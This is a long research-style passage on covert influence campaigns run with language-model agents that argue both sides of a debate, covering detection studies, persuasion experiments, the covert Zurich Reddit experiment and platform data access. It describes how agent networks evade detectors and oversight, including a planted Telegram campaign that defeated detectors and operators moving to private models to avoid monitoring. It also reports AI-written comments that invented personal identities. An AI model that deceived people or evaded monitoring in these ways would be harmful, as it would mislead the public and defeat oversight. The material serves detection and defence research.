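For their second test, Antonakaki and Ioannidis built TeleTwin, a simulated version of this part of Telegram. They gave each of 100 agents the description, sample posts and posting rate of a real channel, and used real messages from 20 state-affiliated channels as the news. They built the agents using only data from March to May, then compared the simulation with what happened from June to August.

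Nobody told the agents that a war had begun on 13 June, yet their daily number of posts about the conflicts rose and fell with the real number, with a correlation of 0.86. A simpler statistical model that posted more whenever the state channels did had a correlation of 0.64. But on the first day of the war, the agents' posts about the conflicts only doubled, while the real channels' posts rose more than tenfold. The agents also devoted 52% of their posts to the conflicts, compared with 27% in reality.

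No detector worked inside TeleTwin. The meaning detector scored about 0.6, though it had been perfect on the same kind of campaign in real data. It had to flag more than half of the 120 other channels to catch 80% of the campaign's channels, mainly because those other channels were too alike. By the detector's measure, the typical simulated channel looked about 40 times as coordinated as the typical real one, because every agent reacted to the same news in the style of the same model. The campaign's channels also published more cover posts than in the first test.

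The failure is therefore due more to the artificial background than to the campaign's skill. It could also happen on real platforms if many ordinary users let a few models write for them, because a campaign would then stand out less.

In TeleTwin, the detector also wrongly flagged some simulated channels that were not part of the campaign. These channels had followed the campaign's channels and begun repeating its claims in their own words, so they closely resembled it. Real supporters and opponents of a policy who pick up a persona's talking points could be mistaken for personas in the same way.

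### Judging accounts by what they do

*Beyond Content* classifies each account by its pattern of actions. The study used 99 Reddit accounts that the platform had linked to the Internet Research Agency, and compared them with ordinary users from the same years, 2015 to 2018. People ran these accounts, so the results apply to language model agents only by analogy.

The method sorts an account's history into 12 situations, such as having just received a hostile reply, and six possible actions, such as starting a thread or waiting for an answer. For every situation *s* and action *a*, the simplest version calculates

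*π*(*a* | *s*) = (times the account did *a* in situation *s*) / (times it was in situation *s*)

This gives 72 numbers that describe the account's behavior, and a classifier learns which patterns are typical of the Russian accounts. The method still relies partly on text, because a language model first labels each reply as agreeing, neutral or disagreeing.

The best version reached an F1 of 94.9%, compared with 91.2% for a classifier that used the text. The difference was much larger for new accounts. After only three actions, the simple version above scored 91.4% and the text classifier 74.2%. The Russian accounts often began by posting several new threads, whereas most newcomers to Reddit begin by replying to someone.

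The researchers then changed the accounts' behaviour to test how well the method held up. Replacing 10% of an account's actions with random ones lowered the simple version's score by only one point, and replacing 40% lowered it to 90.9%. A harder test imitated stolen accounts, which begin with an ordinary user's behaviour and then switch to a troll's. When ordinary behaviour made up half of the history, the score fell to 86.1%, about the same as the text classifier's, and varied more between trials.

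The method missed three Russian accounts every time, and all three put less weight on starting threads than most of the others did. Replies made up 77.5% of one account's actions. Most of the accounts it caught replied little, perhaps because holding a conversation takes an employee longer than starting a thread. Replying takes an agent almost no effort, so a network of agents that mostly talked to people might look more like the three accounts it missed than like the 96 others.

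The high scores also come from a test with equal numbers of trolls and ordinary users, a balance real platforms don't have. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that random sampling often inflates the results of bot detectors. It recommends comparing bots with real users who post as often, training detectors on an older election before testing them on current debates, and testing them on a second platform. *Beyond Content* matched users by length of history but did not test the method on later years or another platform.

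The method does not depend on opinions, which is an advantage against a two-sided operation. When a supporter and an opponent of a reservoir argue with each other, both produce the same record. The method could therefore find personas in both camps at similar rates, if they behave alike, but it would not link them to each other.

### Recognising the model and its software

Agents may produce some new signals that help with detection. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a website can identify which model controls a visiting agent. Fourteen models looked up facts on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon while a script recorded every click, scroll and keypress. A classifier then predicted the model from the actions and the pauses between them.

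Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise language models from their agents' behaviour. Its F1 score was 0.96 for the easiest model to recognise on one task, and averaged about 0.75 across models and tasks, when random guessing would have scored about 0.07. The classifier needed many recorded events, averaging only 0.27 after ten and 0.72 after 100. Changing the agents' timing or instructions lowered its scores sharply, but they mostly recovered once the researchers retrained it on the changed behaviour. Models missing from the training data were hard to recognise as new.

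These fingerprints depended on both the model and the software running it. When Lugoloobi and colleagues ran the same models through a different browser tool, the classifier's accuracy fell to near chance, although training on both tools restored most of it. This dependence on software, which they call a limitation, could help an investigator link two camps, because thousands of unrelated customers use the same model but far fewer also use the same software and settings.

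A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose half of all agent networks use one model, 30% use a second and 20% a third. Two unrelated networks will then use the same model with a probability of

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

If an operator always uses one model for both sides, a match multiplies the odds of a common operator by 1/0.38, or about 2.6. This would raise an investigator's suspicion from 1% to 2.6%. But if the two camps shared custom software that only one unrelated pair in 1,000 would share, the same 1% suspicion would rise to about 91%. Both figures assume that the classifier never makes a mistake, which is far from true.

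Only a platform could use this method on fake accounts, because it requires a script on the pages that the agents visit. It would also miss agents that post without a browser. Lugoloobi and colleagues also assumed that the website already knew its visitor was an agent, so someone would first have to separate agents from people.

*Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes a more active form of detection for cyberattacks. It uses traps that make an attacking agent supply information, such as free text for a change request, that reveals the habits of its model and software. A classifier then compares the agent's response with stored profiles of known models. A social network could in principle question suspicious accounts in a similar way, though real users would also have to answer.

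Regular routines are another possible giveaway. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports that accounts run by language models often act at more regular intervals and in more repetitive sequences than people do. Compressing the record of an account's actions is one way to measure the repetition, since a repetitive record shrinks more. The fox8 bots also had similar mixtures of tweets, replies and retweets, which led Yang and Menczer to suspect that one program set the proportions for all of them. But human staff also have routines, and the Russian accounts in *Beyond Content* were most active during the American early morning.

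### Which signals would join the two camps

The table sorts the signals by how agents are likely to affect them. Finding fake accounts and linking two camps are separate problems, and some signals help with only one.

| Signal | Likely effect of agents | Would it link opposing camps? |
|---|---|---|
| Copied wording | Weaker, since each persona can write its own posts | No, because the camps say different things |
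| Identical timing | Weaker, since personas can keep separate schedules | Sometimes, but real opponents also react to the same news |
| Similar meaning | Possibly stronger within a camp, if the agents share a brief | Only in ways that would also link real opponents |
| Habits of the model | Possibly stronger | Weakly, because unrelated operators use the same models |
| Habits of custom software, including regular schedules | Possibly stronger | Yes, if the same unusual system runs both sides |
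| Common memory files | Possibly stronger | Yes, if the same rare detail or mistake appears on both sides |
| Devices, network addresses and hosting | Mostly unchanged | Yes, although a shared supplier can mislead |
| Supply of accounts | Mostly unchanged | Yes, with the same caveat |

No published experiment seems to have tested shared memory files as a sign of coordination. Such a sign is plausible because at least one real operation, linked to the People's Mojahedin, gave a shared agent its own long-term memory. If an operator's agents share a file of facts about a reservoir, and the file has the wrong date for the council's vote, personas for and against the reservoir might both repeat the mistake. Real people on opposing sides could also repeat it if a local newspaper had printed the wrong date, so an investigator would first have to rule out a public source.

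Most of the signals that could link the two camps come from what the operator shares between them to save money, so an operator who keeps the camps separate loses some of that saving.

On the other hand, agents could keep the two camps' accounts separate more reliably. An employee who writes for both camps may reuse a favourite phrase or log in to the wrong account. Software makes fewer such slips, but it can repeat one across hundreds of accounts, as the fox8 botnet did.

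### Simulations against the field record

Meta says that behavioural and technical signals still expose networks that use AI. In Antonakaki and Ioannidis's Telegram experiment, three standard detectors failed as soon as the campaign changed its behaviour. Both can be true, because the researchers had only public messages to work with.

The simulations make detection easier than it would be in practice in some respects and harder in others. The planted Telegram channels were new, followed a fixed plan and never reacted to a removal. A real operator might use old accounts and change course after losing some. But the planted channels made hardly any mistakes, and mistakes have exposed real operations. Fox8 accounts posted the language model's refusals, and the Uncle Spam operators asked for both sides of the tariff argument in one session. The simulations therefore probably underestimate how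 often investigators find an operation through its mistakes.

Meta's record covers only the networks that Meta caught, and it is mostly about people who used AI tools, so it does not show whether detection works against agents like those in the simulations.

Crude operations are also still common enough to keep older detection methods useful. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) covers 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X, which published 495 million posts between May 2024 and March 2026. A platform that abandoned simple detectors because agents can evade them would miss operators who do not try to evade them. However, this sample does not show that sophisticated accounts are rare, because the accounts in it were identified by their coordination.

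Two independent lists of networks would allow a rough estimate of how many go undetected. Suppose Meta finds 12 networks in a year and outside investigators find 10, with 4 on both lists. Meta has then found 40% of the networks that outsiders found. If that rate holds generally, Meta's 12 networks are 40% of a total of about 30. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations.

The estimate would be too low if the two groups shared leads, because their lists would overlap more than if they had searched independently. It would also be too low if some networks, perhaps including networks of well-run agents, were hard for everyone to find. The public record is not yet good enough for this calculation, because companies do share leads and have described only a few networks run by agents.

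## Whether such campaigns change opinions or deepen division

An undetected network matters only if it changes what people think or do. Most research on this measures whether people moved toward the position the accounts promoted. That measure can miss much of the effect when an operator argues both sides, because the accounts push people in opposite directions.

### Four outcomes

A two-sided campaign could affect:

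- people's own positions on the issue
- hostility between the camps, which political scientists call affective polarization
- beliefs about what other people think, including how far apart the camps are
- trust in the debate, meaning whether people believe that the others taking part are real and sincere

Suppose 1,000 residents, split evenly between supporters and opponents, rate a planned reservoir from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for). One operator then uses personas for a year to harden views on both sides. The results below are invented.

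| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters' average position | 60 | 64 |
| Opponents' average position | 40 | 36 |
| Average position of all residents | 50 | 50 |
| Real gap between the camps | 20 | 28 |
| Gap that residents believe exists | 30 | 50 |
| Warmth toward the other camp (0–100) | 45 | 35 |
| Residents who think most commenters are sincere | 80% | 60% |

A poll that reported only the town's average would show no change, because +4 among supporters and −4 among opponents average to zero. Comparing residents who had seen the personas with those who had not could miss the effect for the same reason. Measuring how far each person had moved from the middle would reveal it.

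The last three rows could change even if nobody's position did. For example, a supporter who reads dozens of furious comments may decide that opponents are extremists without changing their own view of the reservoir.

### Surveys of people who saw the Russian campaign

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,496 Americans whom the polling firm YouGov surveyed several times between April 2016 and the November election. They shared their Twitter account names, so the researchers could collect posts from everyone the respondents followed and identify those from the Russian agency.

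This study found that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's posts, but that 1% was only about 15 respondents. Ten percent of the sample accounted for 98% of exposures. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four of the agency's posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median feed contained none. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the agency's posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents.

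The survey asked people where they stood on eight issues, such as the border wall with Mexico, and where they thought Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton stood. Exposure had no meaningful relationship with people's own positions, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. The researchers estimated that all the exposure together changed Trump's vote by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

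Eady and colleagues gave higher scores to positions closer to Trump's on every issue, so opposite movements on the left and right could have cancelled out. That probably doesn't explain the result, because so little of the exposure was on the left. For the same reason, the study provides little evidence about what the agency's left-wing personas achieved.

The study is good evidence against large effects. For 17 of the 18 measures of positions and perceived polarization, Eady and colleagues could rule out a relationship stronger than 0.2 standard deviations. They cite research in which targeted issue advertisements had an effect of about 0.01 standard deviations, so the campaign could have been several times as effective as those advertisements without the study detecting it. Their data covered only Twitter and recorded which posts appeared in a feed, but not which ones people read.

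*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) measured hostility between parties as well as political views. The study surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, in October and November 2017. Respondents rated the other party from 0 to 100 and said whether they would be unhappy if one of its members married into their family. The study also recorded which political accounts they followed. Contact with the agency's accounts had no significant effect on any of the six outcomes measured.

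However, only 44 people in the main analysis had their first contact with the agency's accounts between the two surveys, against 1,106 who had none. For a simple comparison of two groups that size, the smallest effect that researchers would detect 80% of the time is about

2.8 × √(1/44 + 1/1,106) ≈ 0.43 standard deviations

The researchers' statistical model used more information than a simple comparison, so it may have been somewhat better at detecting effects, but it could still easily have missed a modest rise in hostility. They also analyzed about two years of data on 213 people who had been in contact with the accounts and again found no effect, but this analysis covered only where people placed themselves between liberal and conservative.

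Bail and colleagues could not study the 2016 election, trust in society or whether the accounts made some issues seem more important. They also found that people whose feeds already leaned heavily toward their own party were the most likely to interact with the agency. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* raises this as a problem for the null result, since the same posts may have affected people with less fixed views. It also cites a working paper in which users whom the agency's bots contacted changed the frequency and tone of their tweets, although that evidence is only correlational.

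### How far a conversation with a model moves people

Experiments with language models find much larger effects, but under conditions that few covert operators could reproduce. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* later used a similar design to compare newer models with people, including champion debaters.

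| What participants experienced | Average shift toward the persuader's position | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 points | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Conversation with GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 points | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| A 200-word message written by a model | About 7 points, calculated from the reported gap | Hackenburg and colleagues |
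| Conversation with newer models | 13.9 points | *AI out-persuades expert humans* |
| The same, at human length and speed | About 9.7 points | *AI out-persuades expert humans* |
| Conversation with champion debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points | *AI out-persuades expert humans* |

An operator doesn't need the most advanced model to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to choose the most persuasive of several draft replies, which raised a small open-weight model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Supplying facts and evidence, or at least claims that looked like them, helped more. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

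The newer models beat the debaters mainly because they could write far more. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to a similar length and speed, their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. A persona on social media would need similar limits, because long, instant replies would make it look like a machine.

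The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the later experiments, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A persona that stays in a community could renew its effect by talking to the same people repeatedly, but neither study tested that.

### From a willing conversation to a passing comment

The participants in these experiments were paid, and the typical conversation in the later study lasted 14 minutes. Both studies note that such long exchanges may be hard to reproduce outside a survey. Most people who come across a persona will read a sentence or two and scroll on.

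*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) comes closer to that situation. Its 391 participants each read three comments from other people on topics such as universal basic income and weight-loss drugs. On average, participants then moved slightly toward more balanced positions, by far less than ten points. Some of that movement may have come from people giving less extreme answers the second time they were asked, whatever they had read.

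Reach can matter more than persuasiveness. Suppose 100,000 people read a thread, and 100 of them have a long exchange with a persona that moves each of them by 10 points. The average shift across all readers is 0.01 points. If the persona's comments moved every reader by 0.05 points, their total effect would be five times that of the conversations.

These experiments also mostly measure how well models persuade people who disagree, whereas an operator who wants to divide people will often target those who already agree. In the 2025 study, the average effect was 9.4 points across all participants but 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed, so those who already agreed must have moved less. The headline figures therefore probably overstate how much an agent could strengthen a view someone already holds.

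If agents did persuade people on both sides, they could reduce division. In the reservoir example, an agent arguing against the plan might move supporters from 60 to 50, and an agent arguing for it might move opponents from 40 to 50. The two camps would then agree. Persuasive agents divide people only if each camp mostly listens to agents on its own side, or if agents on the other side push it further away from their position.

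### The covert experiment on Change My View

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts powered by language models on Change My View, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The users did not know they were in an experiment. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta".

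According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, the models wrote 16 replies to each post and another model picked the best. A researcher checked the replies for harmful content. Some replies used only the post, and others also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from earlier posts. A third set came from a model trained on replies that had earned deltas.

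| Replies | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Tailored to the poster | 18% |
| Based only on the post | 17% |
| From the model trained on successful replies | 9% |
| Ordinary human replies | 3% |

Comparing the models with ordinary users probably overstates how persuasive the models are, because many forum users write quick, careless replies. Experienced users who had already earned at least 30 deltas are a fairer comparison, and the tailored replies did better than about 98% of them. Tailoring made almost no difference, much as in the British experiments.

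The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that were not later deleted. If the three sets of replies were about equal in size, the accounts earned roughly 70 deltas on those posts, an overall success rate of about 15%. Counting every deleted post as a failure would lower that rate to about 7%, still above the human figure, but the human figure might also fall if deleted posts were counted the same way.

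A delta shows only that someone publicly acknowledged a good argument, not how far their opinion moved or whether the change lasted. People who post on this forum have also asked to be challenged.

The accounts may have succeeded partly by lying about who was speaking. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the AI-written comments, which the forum's moderators later released. In 43% of them, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a history of trauma. About 65% appealed to personal experience, which no model has. Without equally good replies that made no such claims for comparison, researchers cannot tell how much the invented identities helped.

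The forum requires every direct reply to challenge the original post, so the experiment's accounts argued against whatever each poster believed. Like a two-sided operation, the system would have argued both sides of a debate if people from both camps had posted. But it was trying to move people away from their original views, whereas a divisive operation would try to push them further toward the views they already held.

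The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators made it public on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that critics objected to the lack of informed consent. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

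The moderators opposed publication because they feared it would encourage more such experiments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The university's ethics committee considered the results important and did not require the team to withhold them. In 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, a university spokesperson said the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish. The short summary is therefore the main record of their findings.

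### When artificial accounts argue both sides

No published experiment seems to have secretly placed one operator's accounts on both sides of a real dispute and measured the effect on the public. The closest study with real people, Donkers and Ziegler's *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (2025), gave 122 participants ten minutes on a mock social network where 30 AI-run accounts had argued for and against universal basic income. The accounts were extreme and confrontational for some participants, and moderate and willing to admit doubt for others. The researchers also varied whether the feed favoured one side.

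| Measure (scale of 1 to 5) | Moderate accounts | Extreme accounts |
|---|---|---|
| How polarized the debate seemed | 3.35 | 4.46 |
| How emotional it seemed | 2.44 | 3.58 |
| How much uncertainty people expressed | 2.90 | 2.07 |
| How biased it seemed | 2.92 | 3.51 |

The extreme accounts greatly changed how participants saw the debate, but had no significant overall effect on which way their opinions moved. Participants also wrote fewer comments when the accounts were extreme, averaging 0.28 each compared with 0.77.

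These results fit the idea that a fake argument can change how people see a debate without changing their opinions on the issue. But the debate in the extreme version really was more polarized, so participants who said so were correct. Donkers and Ziegler did not report whether participants came to believe that the public outside the experiment was just as divided, which is what an operator would want. Both versions had artificial accounts on each side, so the study compares a heated fake debate with a calm one and does not show what happens when fake accounts join a real debate. Participants also knew that they were in an experiment.

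*Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (2025) reanalysed the data from the same 122 people and found that the extreme accounts did affect how much people's opinions changed. This may be a real example of the cancellation in the reservoir table, with people moving in opposite directions. It is one result from a small sample, and a larger experiment would have to confirm it.

Other experiments show that artificial participants can affect political division, though these experiments did not test a two-sided campaign. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), American partisans talked about politics with a chatbot. Polarization fell when the conversation defied their expectations, either because a chatbot on their own side disagreed with them or because one on the other side agreed. Personas in a divisive campaign would instead behave as each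 camp expects. That might increase hostility, or it might change little because people already expect such behavior.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) placed AI agents in groups of people settling on shared conventions. The agents changed what the groups agreed on and how strongly, but the effects did not rise steadily with the number of agents. If the same is true of political debate, the size of a fake network would be a poor predictor of its influence.

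*Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* includes a set of simulations, with no real people, in which up to ten extreme accounts on each side tried to influence a mostly moderate population in a network of 50 agents. The extremists divided the moderates most when the two communities had some contact with each other. When the communities were completely separate, the extremists could not reach the other side, and when the communities were fully mixed, other voices diluted the extremists' influence. The researchers wrote the rule that moves agents toward similar opinions and away from distant ones, so the simulations show the effects of that rule but not whether people behave that way.

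Simulating the public with language models doesn't solve this problem. *A Natural Language Agentic Approach to Study Affective Polarization* (2026) ran 50 discussions between one non-partisan agent and ten Republican agents. The non-partisan agent adopted a Republican identity in 64% of the runs and showed strong hatred of the other side in 62%. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* found that real people barely changed their opinions after reading three comments, and that models given those people's profiles imitated the changes poorly. The frequent conversions in the simulation are therefore weak evidence of how human readers would respond.

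### Whether exposure lowers trust

There is less direct evidence about trust than about the other outcomes. Donkers and Ziegler's participants thought the heated debate was more biased, but they could have thought so without doubting that the people in it were real.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that people will trust platforms and one another less once they realise how much online speech may come from machines. Some may retreat to private groups, where they would meet fewer opposing views, and others may listen only to celebrities and verified accounts, leaving ordinary people with less of a voice. The article predicts these effects but does not measure them.

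Eady and colleagues similarly suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, giving them a reason to doubt the 2016 result and perhaps later elections. Their data could not test this either.

Public suspicion can damage a debate more than the fake accounts do. Suppose personas wrote 20 of the 1,000 comments about the reservoir, and after a newspaper exposes them, residents dismiss 200 comments as fake. Even if those 200 include all 20 fakes, the other 180 came from real people. X's announcement of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts may have led people to dismiss real opponents of data centers in the same way.

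But some loss of trust is justified. Any residents who believed that every comment was sincere were wrong about 20 of them, and keeping the operation secret would leave them wrong. The harm comes when residents doubt far more people than the evidence supports.

Researchers could test whether reports about fake networks make people distrust genuine comments, without deceiving anyone about a real dispute. One group would read a report about a fake network, a second would read the same report with figures on how few people the network reached, and a third would read neither. All three would then judge whether a set of comments came from real people. If the first group rejected many more genuine comments than the third, the report would have lowered trust too far. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the figures on reach had limited the damage.

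## Who can see these operations and act on them

No single organisation sees a whole influence operation. AI companies see operators drafting posts, platforms see the accounts that publish them, and outside researchers see whatever is public. When an operator argues both sides of a dispute, one organisation may find the fake accounts on one side and another may find those on the other, without either learning that the same people ran both.

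| Who is looking | What they can see | What they usually miss | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Requests for posts, sometimes for both camps from one customer | Who reads the posts, and anything written with another model | Ban the customer and alert others |
| Platform | Accounts, logins, devices, advertising payments and engagement on its own service | The operator's instructions, and accounts on other platforms | Remove accounts and publish data |
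| Outside researchers | Public posts and websites, across platforms | Logins, payments, prompts and many removed posts | Publish findings and report accounts |
| Governments and courts | Company documents, bank records and witnesses, if they investigate | Operations that nobody has brought to their attention | Prosecute, impose sanctions and warn the public |

An AI company can most easily spot these operations when one customer asks for both sides of a debate, as the Uncle Spam operators did. It can also see that comments come from the same source when a platform might see only unrelated accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes operators linked to Rybar, a Russian network, who had ChatGPT write batches of short comments. Accounts on X and Telegram that seemed to belong to people in different parts of the world then posted them.

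But an AI company sees only the work that customers bring to it. The operators of the Russian think tank in Latin America mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and according to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI mostly did not see them creating campaign content. Operators also switch between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions an operation that Anthropic had exposed. OpenAI could link it to an actor it had disrupted the year before only because Anthropic had published the details. If an operator wrote for one camp with ChatGPT and for the other with Claude, each company would see a customer with consistent opinions.

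### Leads between Meta and OpenAI

Companies partly make up for what they cannot see by sharing leads. OpenAI found the Uncle Spam requests after a lead from Meta, which could not have seen them itself.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes banned accounts, very likely in Russia, that promoted the International Burke Institute, supposedly a group of experts based in Israel. The operators prompted ChatGPT in Russian, mostly asked for comments in English, and told it to hide any sign of their native language. One operator designed logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at five countries and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of the channels' activity. ChatGPT had not written the articles on the institute's website. OpenAI compared 36 of them with other material online and found that 34 were copies, a check that any outside researcher could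 also have done.

Meta used OpenAI's information to find 24 accounts and Pages on its own platforms. Meta's records showed that the operators had spent about $6,400 on ads, mostly in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales.

The two companies' figures suggest very different audience sizes. On Meta's platforms, about 200 accounts followed the Pages and about 200 followed the Instagram accounts, so someone with only Meta's figures would have concluded that the operation had almost no audience. The Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, though some of those could be fake.

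The Burke operation took one side, but leads like these could also connect two opposing camps. Suppose an operator runs accounts that support the reservoir on Facebook and accounts that oppose it on X. Meta and X would each find what looks like a one-sided network. They could discover the connection by comparing devices or phone numbers. An AI company with prompts for both camps could also tell each platform about the other half.

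### When operators run their own models

If an operator runs a downloaded open-weight model on private hardware, the model's developer can't see the prompts, refuse a request or ban the user.

OpenAI saw part of such an operation through a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Later the user had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help. The reports described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones.

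ChatGPT's refusal did not stop the campaign, and OpenAI learned what had happened only because the user still used ChatGPT for office work. An operator who used only private models would leave no such record. If AI companies start catching fewer influence operations, it could mean that fewer operators are using AI, or that more of them have moved to models the companies can't monitor.

The remaining evidence then comes mostly from the platforms, as in the IntelEye case, because an operator still needs accounts and network addresses whichever model writes the posts. Researchers can compare public posts, and leaked files or former employees may reveal who gave the orders. But investigators lose the most direct evidence that one operator worked both sides, a record of the same customer asking for posts on each, unless someone leaks the prompts or the police seize the computers.

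New restrictions on open-weight models would not fix this, because nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. The restrictions could also make detection research harder, since both the Telegram experiment and the simulation of coordinating agents relied on such models.

### What X's removal let others check

In August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, and singled out about 200 that had posted about AI and energy policy. These accounts blamed data centers for higher electricity bills and strain on the grid, and shared cartoons of data center operators getting rich while consumers paid. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, X gave no further detail about who ran the accounts, how they were tied to China, how many people they reached or what the rest were doing.

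Outsiders could still check some of this, as Linvill did with the network's audience, and researchers could compare X's description with an earlier case. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes operators, probably in China, who prompted ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese and posed as Americans criticising data centers. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no evidence that the campaign spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

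The resemblance makes X's claims more believable, but without a list of accounts, outsiders can't check whether X and OpenAI found the same operation. They can't check the attribution to China either. Even a platform's private records may not settle who is responsible. DiResta points out that technical signals can indicate where a network operates without establishing who runs it or whether a government directs it.

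It is also unclear whether the bot farm argued for data centers as well as against them. X described one side of the debate, and a few hundred accounts on the other side could easily be among the remaining 199,800. X could let others test this by releasing a random sample of the whole farm. Suppose 200 of the 200,000 accounts had argued for data centers. The chance that a sample of 3,000 accounts would contain none of them is about

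(1 − 200/200,000)<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 5%

With a sample of only 300, the chance would be about 74%.

The company used to release much more. On 26 October 2022, when it was still called Twitter, it gave researchers the posts of the six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the midterms. Within a week, teams at Stanford and the Atlantic Council published an analysis of the networks' behaviour, their reach and the limits of Twitter's attribution. Elon Musk bought the company the day after the release. DiResta calls the 2026 announcement the company's first public takedown in years.

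### How much outsiders can still examine

The United States has also lost some of the organisations that did this work. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. DiResta describes it and the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, as parts of an infrastructure that the country has since dismantled.

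On paper, the European Union's Digital Services Act places special duties on platforms and search engines that at least a tenth of the EU's population visits each month. These services must assess the risks they pose to elections and public debate, undergo independent audits and give researchers data. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

Under the Digital Services Act, researchers can ask a platform directly for public data or ask a national regulator to order the release of internal data. The second route matters more for two-sided operations, because the records most likely to connect the two sides are internal. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025) announced the detailed rules for this route in July 2025, and applications opened that October.

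Nobody had obtained internal data this way by mid-September 2026. Researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In September, a keynote speaker at a Hamburg conference said that regulators had still approved none (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). Applicants must work at academic institutions, meet strict security standards and apply separately for each platform. Separate applications are a particular problem for researchers who suspect that an operator keeps its two camps on different platforms.

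One team applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened. About 80 working days later, the Irish regulator rejected the request on five of seven criteria. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) explains that the team had not proved its status as vetted researchers or said enough about its independence from commercial interests. Inexperience does not fully explain the rejection, because two of the team's members had previously taken part in a pilot of the procedure.

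Access to public data is further along but uneven. Bruns reports that X has rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three-quarters. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers access. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision bars platforms from using prices to restrict research and from banning scraping (automated copying of public pages) by contract.

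X is trying to overturn the fine, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government is joining the case. X has also promised free access, faster decisions and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers from scraping. The European Commission gave X six months from July 2026 to carry this out, followed by an independent audit, according to *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The board of national regulators had called the overall plan insufficient.

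Researchers who get access to platform data may still find much of it missing. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes an audit of Meta's and TikTok's research tools. During the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, the auditors ran test accounts, recorded every post the platforms showed them, then searched for the same posts in the research tools. On Instagram, 49% of the posts were missing because the accounts that posted them had too few followers. On TikTok, between 18% and 23% of posts became inaccessible within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political content.

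These gaps could make a two-sided operation look one-sided. A follower threshold hides personas with few followers, which may be most of a new network. If a platform removes one camp's posts and misses the other's, a researcher who looks later will find only the posts it missed. Meta also limits queries to 1,000 a week. An operator would probably stage an argument in comments, and Bekavac and Palmieri say that retrieving the comments on a handful of viral posts could use up the week's queries.

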